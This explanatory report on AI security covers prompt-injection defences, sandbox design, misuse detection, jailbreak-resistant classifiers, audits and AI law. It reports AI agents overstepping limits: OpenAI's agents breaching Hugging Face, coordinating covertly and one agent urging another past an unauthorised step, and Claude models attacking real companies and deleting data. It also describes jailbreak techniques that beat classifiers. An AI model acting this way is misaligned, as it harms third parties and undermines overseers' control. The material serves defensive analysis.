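| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign trains the model to resist injected commands | 96% |
| Separate filter | Four detectors classify the input as safe or unsafe | 71% for one, above 90% for three |
| Hidden test | MELON repeats the run with a harmless request and checks whether the model takes the same actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

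The older, fixed attacks had succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2 percent of the time. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, and the human participants as a group succeeded in every scenario.

Filters failed largely because an injected text doesn't have to look hostile. Many successful injections presented the malicious action as company policy, or as a step that the user's task required. A filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of ordinary business mail.

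These percentages show that the defences can be broken, but not how often a typical criminal would succeed. The researchers assumed attackers with plenty of computing power, and their automated attack on the filters had access to each filter's confidence score. They still recommend filters as one layer of defence, because filters need few resources to stop unsophisticated attacks.

The attack success rates in developers' system cards have fallen a lot since then. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports rates of 3.77 percent for indirect attacks and about 0.05 percent for direct ones against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that its successor withstood 99.79 percent of indirect attacks, so 0.21 percent succeeded. Digital Applied (2026), quoting Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, gives a success rate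 of 0.41 percent for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, compared with 2.09 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on an external test of indirect injection. The two companies' figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the models.

A low success rate per attempt is less reassuring if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt on Astra had an independent 0.21 percent chance of success, an attacker would need about 330 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. For Sol, the attacker would need about 18. Real attempts are not independent, however. OpenAI's test attacks also come from GPT-Red, a model it trained to find injections, which is probably better at finding them than most criminals.

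OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra. Nasr and colleagues note that training against adaptive attacks gave real protection in earlier work on image recognition, but only against the kinds of attack used in training. Astra's resistance is therefore probably real, but its score may not hold against a person who devises a new kind of attack.

### Limits on what an agent can do

Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its current task requires. An agent that summarises documents should not be able to delete them, and one that books a meeting should not have access to the company's accounts. Narrow credentials can enforce this when the task is predictable.

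A related rule is never to give one agent all three of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An attacker needs all three to steal data through prompt injection, because the untrusted content carries the attacker's instructions to the model and the outward channel carries the private data to the attacker. The rule doesn't prevent other damage, such as deleted files. It also rules out much of what people want from an assistant, such as answering email, which involves all three.

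CaMeL, a design that researchers published in 2025, tries to keep all three and control how information moves between them:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that lists the steps to take, in a restricted form of Python.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts the values that the program needs, such as a date.
3. The software that runs the program labels every value with its origin.
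4. Before each action, the software checks the labels against a policy. It might, for example, refuse to send a private file to an address that came from a stranger's email.

The untrusted text never reaches the planning model, so it can't add a step to the program. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts CaMeL, which checks each message separately, with an ordinary sandbox, which may allow or forbid email as a whole. If the sandbox allows email, an injected command can still send out sensitive data in a plausible message. The paper also criticises the choice of Python, whose flexibility makes it hard to prove in advance where information can flow, and recommends a simpler, purpose-built language.

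This protection makes the agent somewhat less useful. In its designers' tests, CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system. The loss is probably greater in open-ended work such as debugging, where each step depends on what the agent has just read. Someone also has to write the policies, and if they require the user to confirm too many actions, the user will learn to approve them without looking.

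### An email assistant and a hostile message

Suppose Ana asks her email assistant to find the time of Thursday's meeting and send it to Ben. Her inbox also contains invoices and a message from a stranger, who claims that company policy requires sending a copy of the latest invoice to an outside archive before sending anyone meeting details.

With **one model and a filter**, the assistant can read everything and send to anyone. The filter probably lets the message through because the message looks like routine office mail. The outcome then depends on whether the model follows the message's instructions. If Astra's test rate applied, about 21 of every 10,000 such messages would succeed, and each time the assistant would send out an invoice without Ana's knowledge.

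A designer can instead let the same model read Ana's mailbox and write drafts, but not send them. If the malicious message misleads the model, Ana finds a draft addressed to an unfamiliar archive with an invoice attached. She will probably notice, but she is less likely to if she has already approved fifty harmless drafts that morning. The designer must also block less obvious ways for data to leave. For example, an assistant that can open web addresses could leak stolen text by including it in an address. The drawback is that Ana has to send every message herself.

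Under CaMeL, the assistant plans without reading the inbox. Its plan is to search for the meeting, extract the time and send it to Ben. No step sends an invoice, so the stranger's request has no effect. But if the search picks up the stranger's message, a false time in it could still reach Ben. A policy that accepts the time only from the organiser's address could prevent this. If Ana instead asks the assistant to deal with whatever is in her inbox, the planner can't know the steps in advance, so the assistant has to ask her or do less.

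### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

These designs restrict what an agent does through its approved tools. An agent that can run code may find a software flaw that lets it bypass those restrictions, even if no outsider has misled it. Developers therefore run such agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to contain whatever runs inside it.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit flawed software to retrieve a secret string. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents looked outside the sandbox for help with tasks they could not solve. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during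 the incident.

The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but agents could reach a package service inside OpenAI's network to install software. The service had internet access for downloads. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws to make it send requests to the internet on their behalf. They also left messages for each other on the service, although they were supposed to work separately.

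Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one. Most of the agents already had the secret strings they needed, but reasoned that the test would also check how they had found them. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

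OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. An internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. In early July the agents' activity crashed the package service, and OpenAI rebuilt it, but the leaders who handled the outage did not know how significant the earlier signs were. The agents regained internet access on 8 July, the same day the rebuild was completed, according to the timeline. An alert on 19 July led to the discovery, but by then the agents had also attacked OpenAI's own research network.

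The evaluation also lacked protections that OpenAI's customers receive. In a later test, adding ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. However, instructions only influence what a model tries to do, whereas a sandbox is supposed to contain the model whatever it tries.

Something close to prompt injection also occurred between the agents. One agent planned to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused after noting that this was unauthorised. Another agent then posted a message telling it to go ahead within six minutes. The first agent treated this as permission, although the second had no authority to give it. Other agents read the same message board and refused to take part.

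OpenAI has since moved riskier workloads into more isolated sandboxes. It also added network controls so that compromising one workload or service should not give access to the internet or other internal networks. It continuously uses its own models to attack these boundaries, and trains models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions. OpenAI restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August, after introducing the new requirements. The network controls address the barrier that failed most clearly, but OpenAI describes them only in general terms, so outsiders can't tell which shared services agents can still reach.

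### How Claude models reached real systems

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own evaluations. It searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents on 30 July. In August it found a fourth, from January 2026, in transcripts the first search had missed. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

In all four cases the models were taking security exercises built by the same outside partner. The exercise prompts told them that they had no internet access, although the partner's misconfigured environment provided it. Anthropic describes what followed:

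- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts, but stopped when it realised that they were real.
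- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* describes the incidents at both companies as escapes. That word fits OpenAI's agents, which broke through a boundary, better than Anthropic's models, which found the connection already open. At Anthropic, the configuration of the test environment failed, and the company admits that it had been relying largely on this one layer of protection. Even a sandbox without software flaws would not have helped with the same connection left open.

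Anthropic at first thought that the models had attacked real targets because they believed everything was simulated, but it later withdrew that explanation. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model usually continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was much less likely to continue when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Clear limits in the prompt can therefore help with some models, but they are not a substitute for a closed network.

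Anthropic paused its evaluations of unreleased models' hacking skills, moved its own high-risk tests to stronger sandboxes, and now asks outside partners to follow a set of rules:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default. It may connect only to the model's API, with the API keys kept outside, and the partner verifies this before every evaluation.
- Before the test, the model tries to break out under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox.
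- The partner confirms that every task can be solved, because agents facing an impossible task often look for other ways to complete it.
- The prompt gives the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and not as claims about the environment that may turn out to be false.

Checking that tasks can be solved would have removed a major cause of the Hugging Face incident, but this is hard to do for the most difficult tests because even experts might not know whether a solution exists. Both companies also extended automated monitoring of their own agents.

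None of these rules would have prevented a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after testers deliberately gave it internet access. When a test needs the internet, the operator can't rely on a closed network and has to restrict which systems the agent may contact, or stop it when it goes beyond its task.

Newer models still need such barriers. In a simulated version of the misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. An outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files beyond its environment, an incident Anthropic rated as low-severity.

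## Detecting misuse by people with access

Providers detect misuse in layers. Classifiers, programs that score each request and answer, block the most dangerous content while the model is still writing. Other software searches an account's history for patterns that don't show up in a single conversation. Human investigators read the most suspicious cases, trace linked accounts and decide whom to ban. The provider can then share its findings with other AI companies and the authorities, since a banned customer may go to a competitor.

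Mistakes do more harm at each successive layer. Someone whose harmless question is blocked can rephrase it, but a wrongful ban may shut down a business that depends on the model. A provider can therefore use a classifier to block messages on fairly weak evidence, but it needs much stronger evidence before banning a customer.

### Ten million conversations a day

Malicious conversations are so rare that even an accurate classifier will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier catches 95 percent of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest. That produces 95 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. At ten minutes per alarm, the provider would need about 210 full-time reviewers, who would spend nearly all their time reading innocent people's conversations.

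Suppose a second check, equally accurate and independent of the first, examines only the flagged conversations. It keeps about 90 of the 95 true alarms and only 10 of the 10,000 false ones. Two or three reviewers can handle the remaining alarms, nine in ten of which are real, but the service now misses ten malicious conversations a day instead of five.

But real checks are not independent. Many false alarms come from people such as toxicology students and crime novelists, whose questions look dangerous to any classifier. If the second check wrongly flagged 20 percent of these conversations instead of 0.1 percent, 2,000 false alarms would remain. Misses also overlap, because a disguise that gets past one classifier will often get past another trained on the same examples.

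Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents includes a second check of this kind. According to thezvi, it reduced false alarms about 185-fold but also discarded most of the true alarms for two types of case. The ideal second check in the example reduces false alarms 1,000-fold and loses only 5 percent of true alarms.

### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has published detailed tests of two generations of classifiers designed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It permits explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model used the list to generate example requests and answers. The researchers added translations, paraphrases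 and known jailbreaks, then trained two classifiers on the result. One checks the request. The other checks the answer as the model writes it, estimating after each token whether the complete answer will be harmful, so it can stop the model mid-sentence.

The main aim was to prevent universal jailbreaks, methods that get past the safeguards on most questions in a field. An amateur trying to build a weapon would need reliable help with many steps, so a jailbreak that works only once is much less dangerous.

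Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype protected by classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got it to answer all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. But the prototype refused far more harmless requests than later versions did. An improved version raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model. In automated tests, it blocked more than 95 percent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 percent without classifiers. The paper therefore doesn't show that a single system can both resist human attackers and refuse few harmless requests.

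People later broke this generation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports one universal jailbreak from a public challenge. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports four jailbreaks from further tests. These obtained answers to every target question at half the detail of an unprotected model, after 27 hours of work on average. Some attackers scattered a harmful request across harmless-looking text for the model to reassemble. Others had the model answer in code words, which look harmless to a classifier that checks only the answer. These disguises also made the model less capable. Its score on a test of advanced science fell from 74 percent to 49 percent with one disguise and 32 percent with another.

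Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with a single one that reads the answer together with the request. This made code words easier to recognise but took 50 percent more computation, so they added a lighter first stage that passes only suspicious exchanges to the full classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the model has already computed while producing its answer. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, such a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

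When the probe's score is high, the full classifier also scores the exchange, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to refuse. Over a month, the probe escalated about 5.5 percent of real traffic and the system refused 0.05 percent. At the same rates, a service with 10 million conversations a day would escalate 550,000 and refuse 5,000.

The team compared four designs. It counted a jailbreak as serious if it obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions:

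| Design | Relative computing cost | Serious jailbreaks | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in cost is large and easy to measure. Anthropic puts the remaining overhead at about 1 percent of the cost of running the model. The gain in robustness is less certain and could be due to chance, even though people spent about 1,736 hours attacking the final version. At the oldest design's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four serious jailbreaks on average, but one or none about 12 percent of the time.

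Anthropic also says that refusals fell by 87 percent, from 0.38 percent with the system in the 2025 paper to 0.05 percent with the new one. Compared with the older design in the team's table, refusals fell by only about a third.

The probe also makes the two stages more independent. On a set of jailbreak attempts, its scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a small classifier worked better than combining two classifiers, probably because the probe uses the model's internal state as well as the text.

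No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the final version. Experts outside the programme found some for the two-stage version without a probe, using automated tools and considerable effort. According to thezvi, the UK AI Security Institute appears to be much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. Whether testing finds a jailbreak therefore depends on the testers as well as the system.

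### What single conversations hide

Classifiers for dangerous content would have found nothing to block in one of the largest frauds in Anthropic's September 2026 report, because each conversation looked like ordinary role-play. An app studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps on which, over two weeks in April, Claude played more than 4,700 personas and chatted with at least 25,000 people. The studio deceived users by advertising the apps as fully human and selling them coins to keep chatting. It also paid real people to make video calls to convince suspicious users that their matches were real.

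In a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, including some where users disclosed serious illness or distress, the model identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. The accounts were easier to recognise by their connections, because most belonged to proxy networks that resell access to Claude.

An account's history can also expose a project that someone has divided into harmless-looking pieces. If a malicious customer spreads a project over 200 conversations and the classifier has a 5 percent chance of flagging each one, about 190 will get through, but the account will collect around ten flags. An ordinary customer with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent would have only about a two-in-a-million chance of collecting even five flags over the same number of conversations. But a toxicologist doing legitimate work would also collect many flags, so a high count is a reason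 to investigate, not proof of misuse.

People do divide their work in this way. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian developer of surveillance malware, but the safeguards were less consistent when the developer split the work into smaller sessions. A group in northern Yemen used the same tactic to develop guidance software for rockets. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of its requests, and the group later test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success.

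Searching an account's history works best if each account belongs to one person. One account in Anthropic's report was a reseller's relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. An investigator can learn little about any one customer from the flags on such an account.

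### An investigation into virus research

In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project aimed to identify mutations that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Anthropic's staff investigated further because the applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute.

One platform served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. It routed their requests through servers in the United States and used a service with zero data retention, so nobody stored the conversations for later review. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to shut down the relays, and informed the affected AI companies and government authorities.

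The operator regained access within days. The developers had also built a fallback that used a competitor's more permissive model for requests Claude would refuse, and their tests failed if such a request reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code, which the developers presented as a way to reduce excessive refusals. The classifier had worked as intended and the investigation had uncovered the network, but the researchers could still get help.

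In another case, the safeguards limited how useful Claude was. A researcher outside the US spent several weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Because the classifiers on stronger Claude models block such work, the researcher used the older Sonnet 4 and then the small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models provided mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. A filter that people can avoid may therefore still reduce harm if the alternatives are less capable.

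Only one case of misuse in Anthropic's report, a distillation case, involved its Fable or Mythos models. Their stronger safeguards may explain this, but these models also have fewer users than the older ones, and the report can include only misuse that Anthropic detected.

### 133 million unfiltered conversations

The 133 million contractor conversations that bypassed Anthropic's biological filters also escaped its other checks. According to The Next Web, because of an error, a single setting meant for internal use disabled both the blocking and the logging of flagged conversations. Nobody could later find a suspicious exchange without going back to the raw transcripts.

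About 50,000 people had this access. Outside vendors had vetted them, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers in Anthropic's threat model. Anthropic thinks someone with harmful intentions could probably have got a job at a vendor, for instance testing models for weaknesses, before April 2026.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had both harmful and legitimate purposes.

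This is fairly good evidence that large-scale misuse did not occur. It is weaker evidence against misuse by a few careful individuals, because reading the flagged transcripts can't show what Sonnet 5 missed. Anthropic now thinks it more likely that other such gaps exist. A classifier's measured accuracy applies only to the traffic that reaches it, so a provider also has to test whether every route to the model passes through the classifier. One simple test would be to send a known forbidden request along each route and check that the system blocks and records it.

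### Requests that attackers and defenders share

A request to find the flaw in a login page may come from the engineer who has to fix it or from a thief. Biology has the same dual-use problem, because experiments that show how a virus evades the immune system can help design a vaccine or a weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the biology cases "an incredibly nuanced situation". He said the company did not know whether research on the chikungunya virus was meant for a weapon.

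The person making a request may not know that it serves a harmful purpose. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work. A classifier that looks for stated harmful intent will mainly catch people who carelessly disclose it.

In two of Anthropic's cases, researchers used Claude to design or modify toxins for state-supported programmes. Their stated aims were mostly medical, and related toxins do have medical uses. One researcher told Claude to keep the substances' identities vague in progress reports. The biology classifier let most of this work through because it was designed to keep novices from making known weapons with catastrophic potential. Blocking all toxin research would have stopped these projects, but also work on painkillers.

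Anthropic has moved this boundary in both directions. It launched Claude Fable 5 with much broader restrictions on biology than earlier models. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company later described harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. The new version blocks far fewer benign questions but still generally catches harmful and dual-use research. This helps students and doctors, but not vaccine researchers whose legitimate work is dual-use.

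### Trusted access and identity checks

A provider that can't judge a request by its content can consider who is making it. Anthropic concluded from its biology cases that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. Under such a programme, people or organisations that pass a check get a model with fewer restrictions, while everyone else gets the filtered version. If vetting removes most malicious users, a larger share of the remaining dual-use requests is legitimate, and the provider can refuse fewer of them.

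Anthropic already restricts access to its models' hacking skills. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* describes Claude Mythos as the version of Fable 5 without its safeguards, available only to trusted organisations. In February 2026, OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme in which individual security specialists verify their identity and companies can apply for a whole team.

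This arrangement works only if the public version's safeguards hold. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and three days later the US government restricted it because of a jailbreak that unlocked hacking abilities. The restrictions ended on 30 June, after Anthropic had dealt with the jailbreak. Some jailbreaks unlock only minor misbehaviour. Anthropic notes that developers and governments have no agreed scale for the severity of jailbreaks, and it has proposed one. Without an agreed scale, it is hard to say which jailbreaks justify withdrawing a model from everyone.

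Trusted access also has disadvantages for honest users. A large company can easily prove that it employs security staff, but an independent researcher or a student may have no institution to vouch for them. People in countries that a provider doesn't serve have no legitimate way to apply. If the best defensive tools go only to established organisations, small hospitals and volunteer software projects may be left with weaker ones, even though they too need to find flaws before attackers do.

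An institution's name is also weak evidence of good intentions. The bird flu researcher worked in what Anthropic calls a credible institutional context. Vetting based on credentials could approve a scientist in a state weapons programme and reject an honest amateur. Criminals can get past identity checks by taking over sessions that real people have verified. Outsiders can also get around a list of approved users, as the contractors did when they reached Mythos Preview through a labelling platform.

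The other main drawback is the loss of privacy. An identity check links a person's name to everything they ask, which may include questions about an illness or a legal problem. Someone who breaks into the provider's systems could steal these records, and a government could demand them. Storing conversations for longer makes both outcomes more damaging.

Investigators can't reconstruct a misuser's history if nobody has kept it. The chikungunya platform hid its content by using zero data retention. This is a good argument against offering zero retention unconditionally on the most capable models, but a weaker one for keeping everyone's conversations indefinitely. A provider could delete most conversations after a short period, keep flagged ones longer, and record which employees read them. This would still expose some innocent people's conversations, because most flags are false.

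### Other providers and private models

Someone who encounters good safeguards at one company can try another. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested four companies' leading models in July 2026 with 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques. It counted a combination as universal if it worked on more than 75 percent of the harmful requests in at least one field, such as chemical weapons or hacking. It found 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5, at an average cost of $58 each, and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an average of $278 each.

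Of 500 combinations chosen by experts, 385 were universal for Grok and 231 for Gemini. None of the random or expert combinations was universal for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests excluded attacks that adapt to the model's responses, so those two models may still be vulnerable to them. The difference between companies matters more for misuse, because a determined user needs only one capable model with poor safeguards. Sharing findings helps only if the other companies act on them.

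None of these layers covers an open-weight model run privately. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform uses a language model run on local machines to write reports on people. Anthropic banned the consultant, which stopped Claude's help with design and programming, but the platform kept working.

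## Audits, standards and legal duties

Outsiders can rarely inspect an AI company's defences, so they depend on assurance, which is evidence that gives them good reason to believe a system is secure. A system can be secure even if the company cannot prove it. Compliance, which means meeting a list of requirements, does not guarantee security. For example, a company can satisfy a checklist by requiring a second employee to approve access to model weights, even if that employee never reads the requests.

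### Four kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Who controls its scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company statement | Facts that only insiders know, including weaknesses | Whatever the company omits or has not noticed | The company |
| Certification | Whether the company follows a recognised set of procedures | Systems outside the certificate, and attacks the standard ignores | The company, within the standard's rules |
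| Outside audit | Whether particular controls work in practice | Problems outside the sample or the agreed questions | The company and auditor by contract, or a regulator |
| Attack by a hired team | A route that works, including one that combines several small flaws | Routes the team lacked the time, skill or permission to try | Usually the company |

A company's admissions can be strong evidence because it knows its own systems best. Anthropic, for example, conceded that its security was not good enough for its most capable models. Reassuring statements are weaker evidence because the company chooses what to disclose. California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

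To certify a company under ISO/IEC 27001, a common international standard, an auditor checks that it has a working system for managing security risks. The company decides which sites and services the certificate covers, so a certificate for the office network is no evidence that the training cluster is secure. SOC 2, common among American cloud companies, is a report in which an accounting firm assesses a company's controls against general criteria. In the more demanding version, the firm also tests whether the controls worked over a period of months.

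An audit can examine specific controls more closely, but usually only through a sample. If 1 percent of approvals for access to the model weights broke the two-person rule, an auditor who checked 25 approvals at random would have a 22 percent chance of finding a violation. The auditor would have to check about 300 for a 95 percent chance. Auditors also need access to a company's internal systems. Anthropic disputed the December 2026 assessments of its security level partly because the assessors had not seen its systems.

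A hired team that breaks in proves that at least one route works, but a failed attempt proves much less. RAND's security level 3 (SL3) is meant to withstand ten professionals working for several months. A test by four people over two weeks involves only about 5 percent of the effort of ten people over four months. The test contract also often forbids methods that real thieves use, such as bribery.

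### What existing standards miss

In *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, compared common security standards with the needs of data centres that train frontier models. The standards included ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 and NIST's SP 800-53, the catalogue that the draft SL5 standard builds on. The foundation found that these standards work well in conventional data centres and that many of their controls are still necessary, but that the standards were not designed for AI training.

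Conventional defences inspect traffic as it enters or leaves a network. In a training cluster, most traffic passes between accelerators, over links that have no points where a defender could inspect it or enforce rules. Monitoring tools that work in an office network may also be unable to keep up with the volume.

The standards also contain too little guidance on checkpoints, the copies of a model's weights that the software saves during training so that it can resume after a fault. These copies are portable, so keeping several backups in different places, a sensible policy for ordinary data, can make a model easier to steal.

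Other gaps concern the equipment. An intruder who takes over the management network can spread through the whole cluster. Few companies make AI accelerators, so buyers have little power to demand better firmware. Outside classified facilities, data-centre standards rarely require enough protection against eavesdropping on electromagnetic emissions.

Responding to an intrusion is difficult too, because stopping a training run wastes computing time. At $2 an hour per accelerator, shutting down a cluster of 100,000 accelerators for a day to look for an intruder costs $4.8 million. An operator that has not decided in advance which signs justify a shutdown will be tempted to wait.

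The foundation recommends starting from NIST's controls for high-impact systems and adding an overlay for AI. It also recommends that operators give checkpoint storage and the management network especially strong protection, and that the industry agree on terms for incidents such as weight theft and the sabotage of a training run. The analysis covers only training centres with a single owner and user, so it does not address the added problems of running a public inference service on rented machines.

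### The NIST drafts and the ETSI baseline

NIST is working on several documents that could fill some of these gaps. Its Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. NIST published a preliminary draft in December 2025, and the law firm Covington still described it as preliminary in June 2026. A separate project, Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, adapts SP 800-53 to particular uses. NIST's August 2025 proposal lists generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers.

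SP 800-239, the data-centre analysis by Guo and Tomlinson, came out as an initial public draft on 27 July 2026, and the comment period ended on 25 September. Unlike the foundation's study, it covers data centres that several customers share. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* notes that the draft divides responsibility among operators, customers and model owners, but puts more emphasis on operators. The draft is meant to serve as a basis for later guidelines, so an auditor can't yet use it as a checklist of controls.

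Europe has a finished baseline standard for securing AI systems. The UK government published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025, with 13 principles that cover a system from design to disposal. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification, TS 104 223, that April and later into a European standard, EN 304 223. The principles, which include threat modelling, supply chain security, testing and monitoring, are a minimum for organisations that build or run AI systems. A company that follows them can reasonably claim good basic practice, but not protection against intelligence services.

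### Duties under the EU AI Act

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for general-purpose models with systemic risk and for their physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. Fines can reach 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

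The Act does not define "adequate". Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. A company that signs its safety and security chapter must specify which attackers its defences are meant to stop, including non-state outsiders, insiders and any others it expects, and then put suitable defences in place. Models less capable than one whose weights are already public are exempt. Under the code, providers should also send the authorities an initial report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of weights.

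Anthropic signed the code, but its current safeguards are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or advanced state attacks. This is hard to reconcile with a duty to plan for insiders and expected attackers. The Commission could still accept that a company is working towards a goal it has not reached. Its decision would show how much security counts as "adequate".

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to resist outsiders' attempts to change how they behave. Where appropriate, they must include measures against data poisoning and attacks on confidentiality. These requirements were originally due to apply to most such systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to 16 months.

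### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders. SB 53 sets no minimum level of protection, so a company with a modest plan complies if it follows that plan. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

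This approach gives companies' promises legal force. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. The group says that OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and has not done so.

As signed in 2025, SB 53 requires developers to report certain critical safety incidents to California within 15 days, but the theft of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A foreign intelligence service could therefore steal a developer's best model without the developer having to report it under this law. Publicly traded American companies must also disclose cyber incidents that are material to investors, but disclosure under those rules does not depend on how much the theft endangers anyone else.

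OpenAI had opposed California's SB 53. In August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, it asked the state to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers each company should have: internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the results. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. President Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies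 should police themselves.

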